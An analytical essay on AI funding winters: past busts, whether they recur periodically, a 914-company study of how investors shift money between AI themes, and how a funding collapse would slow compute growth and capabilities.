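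The best figures for this winter track conference attendance and individual companies, not total funding. They come from 虎嗅网's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a study of 914 AI companies by the Chinese publication 动察Beating. Attendance at the main American AI conference fell 74 per cent, from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993. Symbolics, the best-known maker of Lisp machines, filed for bankruptcy in 1993, and a financial company bought its assets two years later for about $535,000.

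The second AI winter ended somewhere between the mid-1990s and 2012, depending on whether one dates its end by progress or by investment. During the 1990s, researchers turned to statistical methods and often avoided calling their work "AI". These methods improved as data and computing power became cheaper. Large investments returned after neural networks won the image-recognition contest of 2012.

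### Why two winters give no period

Two winters provide only one interval. If they began in 1974 and 1987, the interval is 13 years, and adding 13 repeatedly gives 2000, 2013 and 2026 as the dates of later winters. This rule failed badly in 2013, when investment in neural networks was taking off, although the 2026 date looks impressive after this autumn's fall in AI shares.

A forecaster also needs at least two intervals to estimate how much they vary, and here there is only one. Even its length of 13 years is uncertain, because counting from the ALPAC report in 1966 would make it 21 years. 动察Beating's researchers count only the late 1980s as a real winter, because that was when money and people left together, and this leaves no interval. Roman and Bertolotti did not fit their model of AI winters to data on AI funding, so it can't make up for the missing intervals.

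Long-wave chronologies don't explain the dates of the AI winters either. The first winter began at about the same time as the downswing that Korotayev and Tsirel date to 1974–91. But the AI boom of the 1980s came in the middle of that downswing, and the second winter started near its end and continued into the next upswing. A fifty-year wave would have only one trough in this period, but AI had two winters with a boom between them.

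Perez's theory fits the AI winters no better. Both winters fell in the installation half of the computing revolution, when she expects investors to invest heavily in new technologies, and both began well before the crashes of 2000 and 2008. AI was a small field at the time, so this isn't strong evidence against her account of the wider economy, but the earlier winters don't support using her stages to predict another one.

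Broken promises are a more popular warning sign, but they are too common to be much use. Researchers at 动察Beating collected 239 public predictions about AI with a target year. Of the 124 they assigned an outcome, 13 came true on time, 5 came true late, 17 came true in part and 89 had not come true. Elon Musk made 78 of the 239, so the results partly reflect one person's optimism. Still, AI companies and researchers missed their targets throughout the boom of the past decade without causing a winter.

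### Where AI investors moved their money

动察Beating's main finding is that investors usually abandon a theme within AI rather than AI as a whole. The researchers divided the field's history into fifteen themes, such as expert systems, self-driving cars and language models, and added up each theme's yearly funding. A theme's funding fell by more than half from one year to the next in 14 of the 84 cases where they could make the comparison.

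Some of these falls were severe. Companies that automate office work raised $5.1 billion in 2021 but averaged less than $0.7 billion a year over the next two years. Funding for self-driving cars fell from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023. Funding for developers of the most advanced models, however, rose from $1.1 billion in 2022 to $18 billion in 2023. Investors also sometimes returned to old themes. For example, self-driving companies raised $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026.

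Total private investment in AI worldwide was much steadier. According to Stanford University's AI Index, it fell 28 per cent, from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $104.3 billion in 2023, then rose to $344.7 billion in 2025. It has not fallen by more than 22 per cent in any single year since 2013.

The figures for single themes are a useful base rate. If a theme's funding has a one-in-six chance of halving each year, and the years are independent, it has a 42 per cent chance of halving at least once in three years. The years are probably not independent, because rising interest rates and falling technology shares hit many themes together in 2022. One large deal can also halve or double a small theme's total.

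The claim about the whole field is weaker than the 914 companies suggest. It depends on the AI Index totals, which in this study start in 2013 and contain one downturn, so they can't show that capital stayed in AI between the late 1980s and 2013. They also leave out most government money, the kind of funding that disappeared in the 1970s.

The company sample has its own biases. The researchers looked for notable firms in industry rankings, stock-exchange lists, databases of dead companies and research reports. They included failures, which is better than studying only survivors, but the sample probably still omits obscure firms that failed quietly. Of the 188 companies that had closed or been absorbed, only 25 did so before 2010 and 97 have done so since 2023, so the sample mostly reflects the recent boom.

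Company labels also distort the investment figures. A company that analysed images in 2019 may have described itself as a language-model company in 2023, so money appears to move between themes when it has stayed with the same firm. Companies outside AI also call themselves AI companies when the label attracts investors, which makes the AI investment total grow faster in good years.

Even if the finding is correct, the present boom may be too concentrated for investors to repeat the pattern. Developers of advanced models raised $294.2 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, while self-driving cars, AI chips and AI drug discovery together raised $43 billion. If funding for the model developers halved, funding for the other three areas would have to more than quadruple to make up the difference. AI also took 82.7 per cent of American venture capital in 2026, up from 35.3 per cent in 2021,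 which leaves less money in other sectors for investors to move into AI.

### How a funding bust would affect capabilities

A bust would slow AI progress mainly through computing budgets. 张 reports that Deutsche Bank's review found the computing power behind major AI systems has grown about fourfold a year in the deep-learning era, compared with about 1.4-fold before. Much of that growth comes from spending. According to Epoch AI's page *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

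Anthropic's spending is quadrupling every year, a pace that can't last long with or without a bust. From an annual rate of $40 billion, it would reach about $2.6 trillion by late 2029. Developers that spend this way depend heavily on outside money. 虎嗅网 reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November. Without counting revenue, that would pay for two years of computing at the third-quarter rate, but only about one year if spending kept quadrupling.

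Spending isn't the only source of progress. A rough way to combine the sources is

effective computing = spending × computing per dollar × efficiency of methods.

Suppose spending grows fourfold a year, computing per dollar 1.3-fold and the efficiency of methods threefold. Effective computing then grows about 16-fold a year. If spending stopped growing, effective computing would still grow about fourfold a year. If spending halved in one year, it would still roughly double. The growth rates for hardware and methods are only illustrative, but the example shows why a large fall in investment could slow progress without stopping it.

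This calculation is probably too optimistic about a long bust. Researchers need computing power to find more efficient methods, so a smaller budget would eventually slow that progress too. AI systems probably can't yet offset the slowdown by taking over the research, since METR doubted that even Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate it. Prices might also fall more slowly. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors cover AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices may come from this subsidy.

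Other effects would work in the opposite direction. Existing data centres would keep running, and bankrupt owners would sell or rent out their chips cheaply. Developers with paying customers or profitable parent companies could use that equipment to train better models while their rivals closed. The benefit would last only a few years if chips age as quickly as Storm expects.

Capabilities kept improving during the second winter. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, trained a neural network on a single workstation to read handwritten digits, and banks later used the technique on cheques. AT&T could afford this work because its income came from telephones. Google could similarly pay for AI research out of its advertising revenue, but training a leading model today would take far more computing power.
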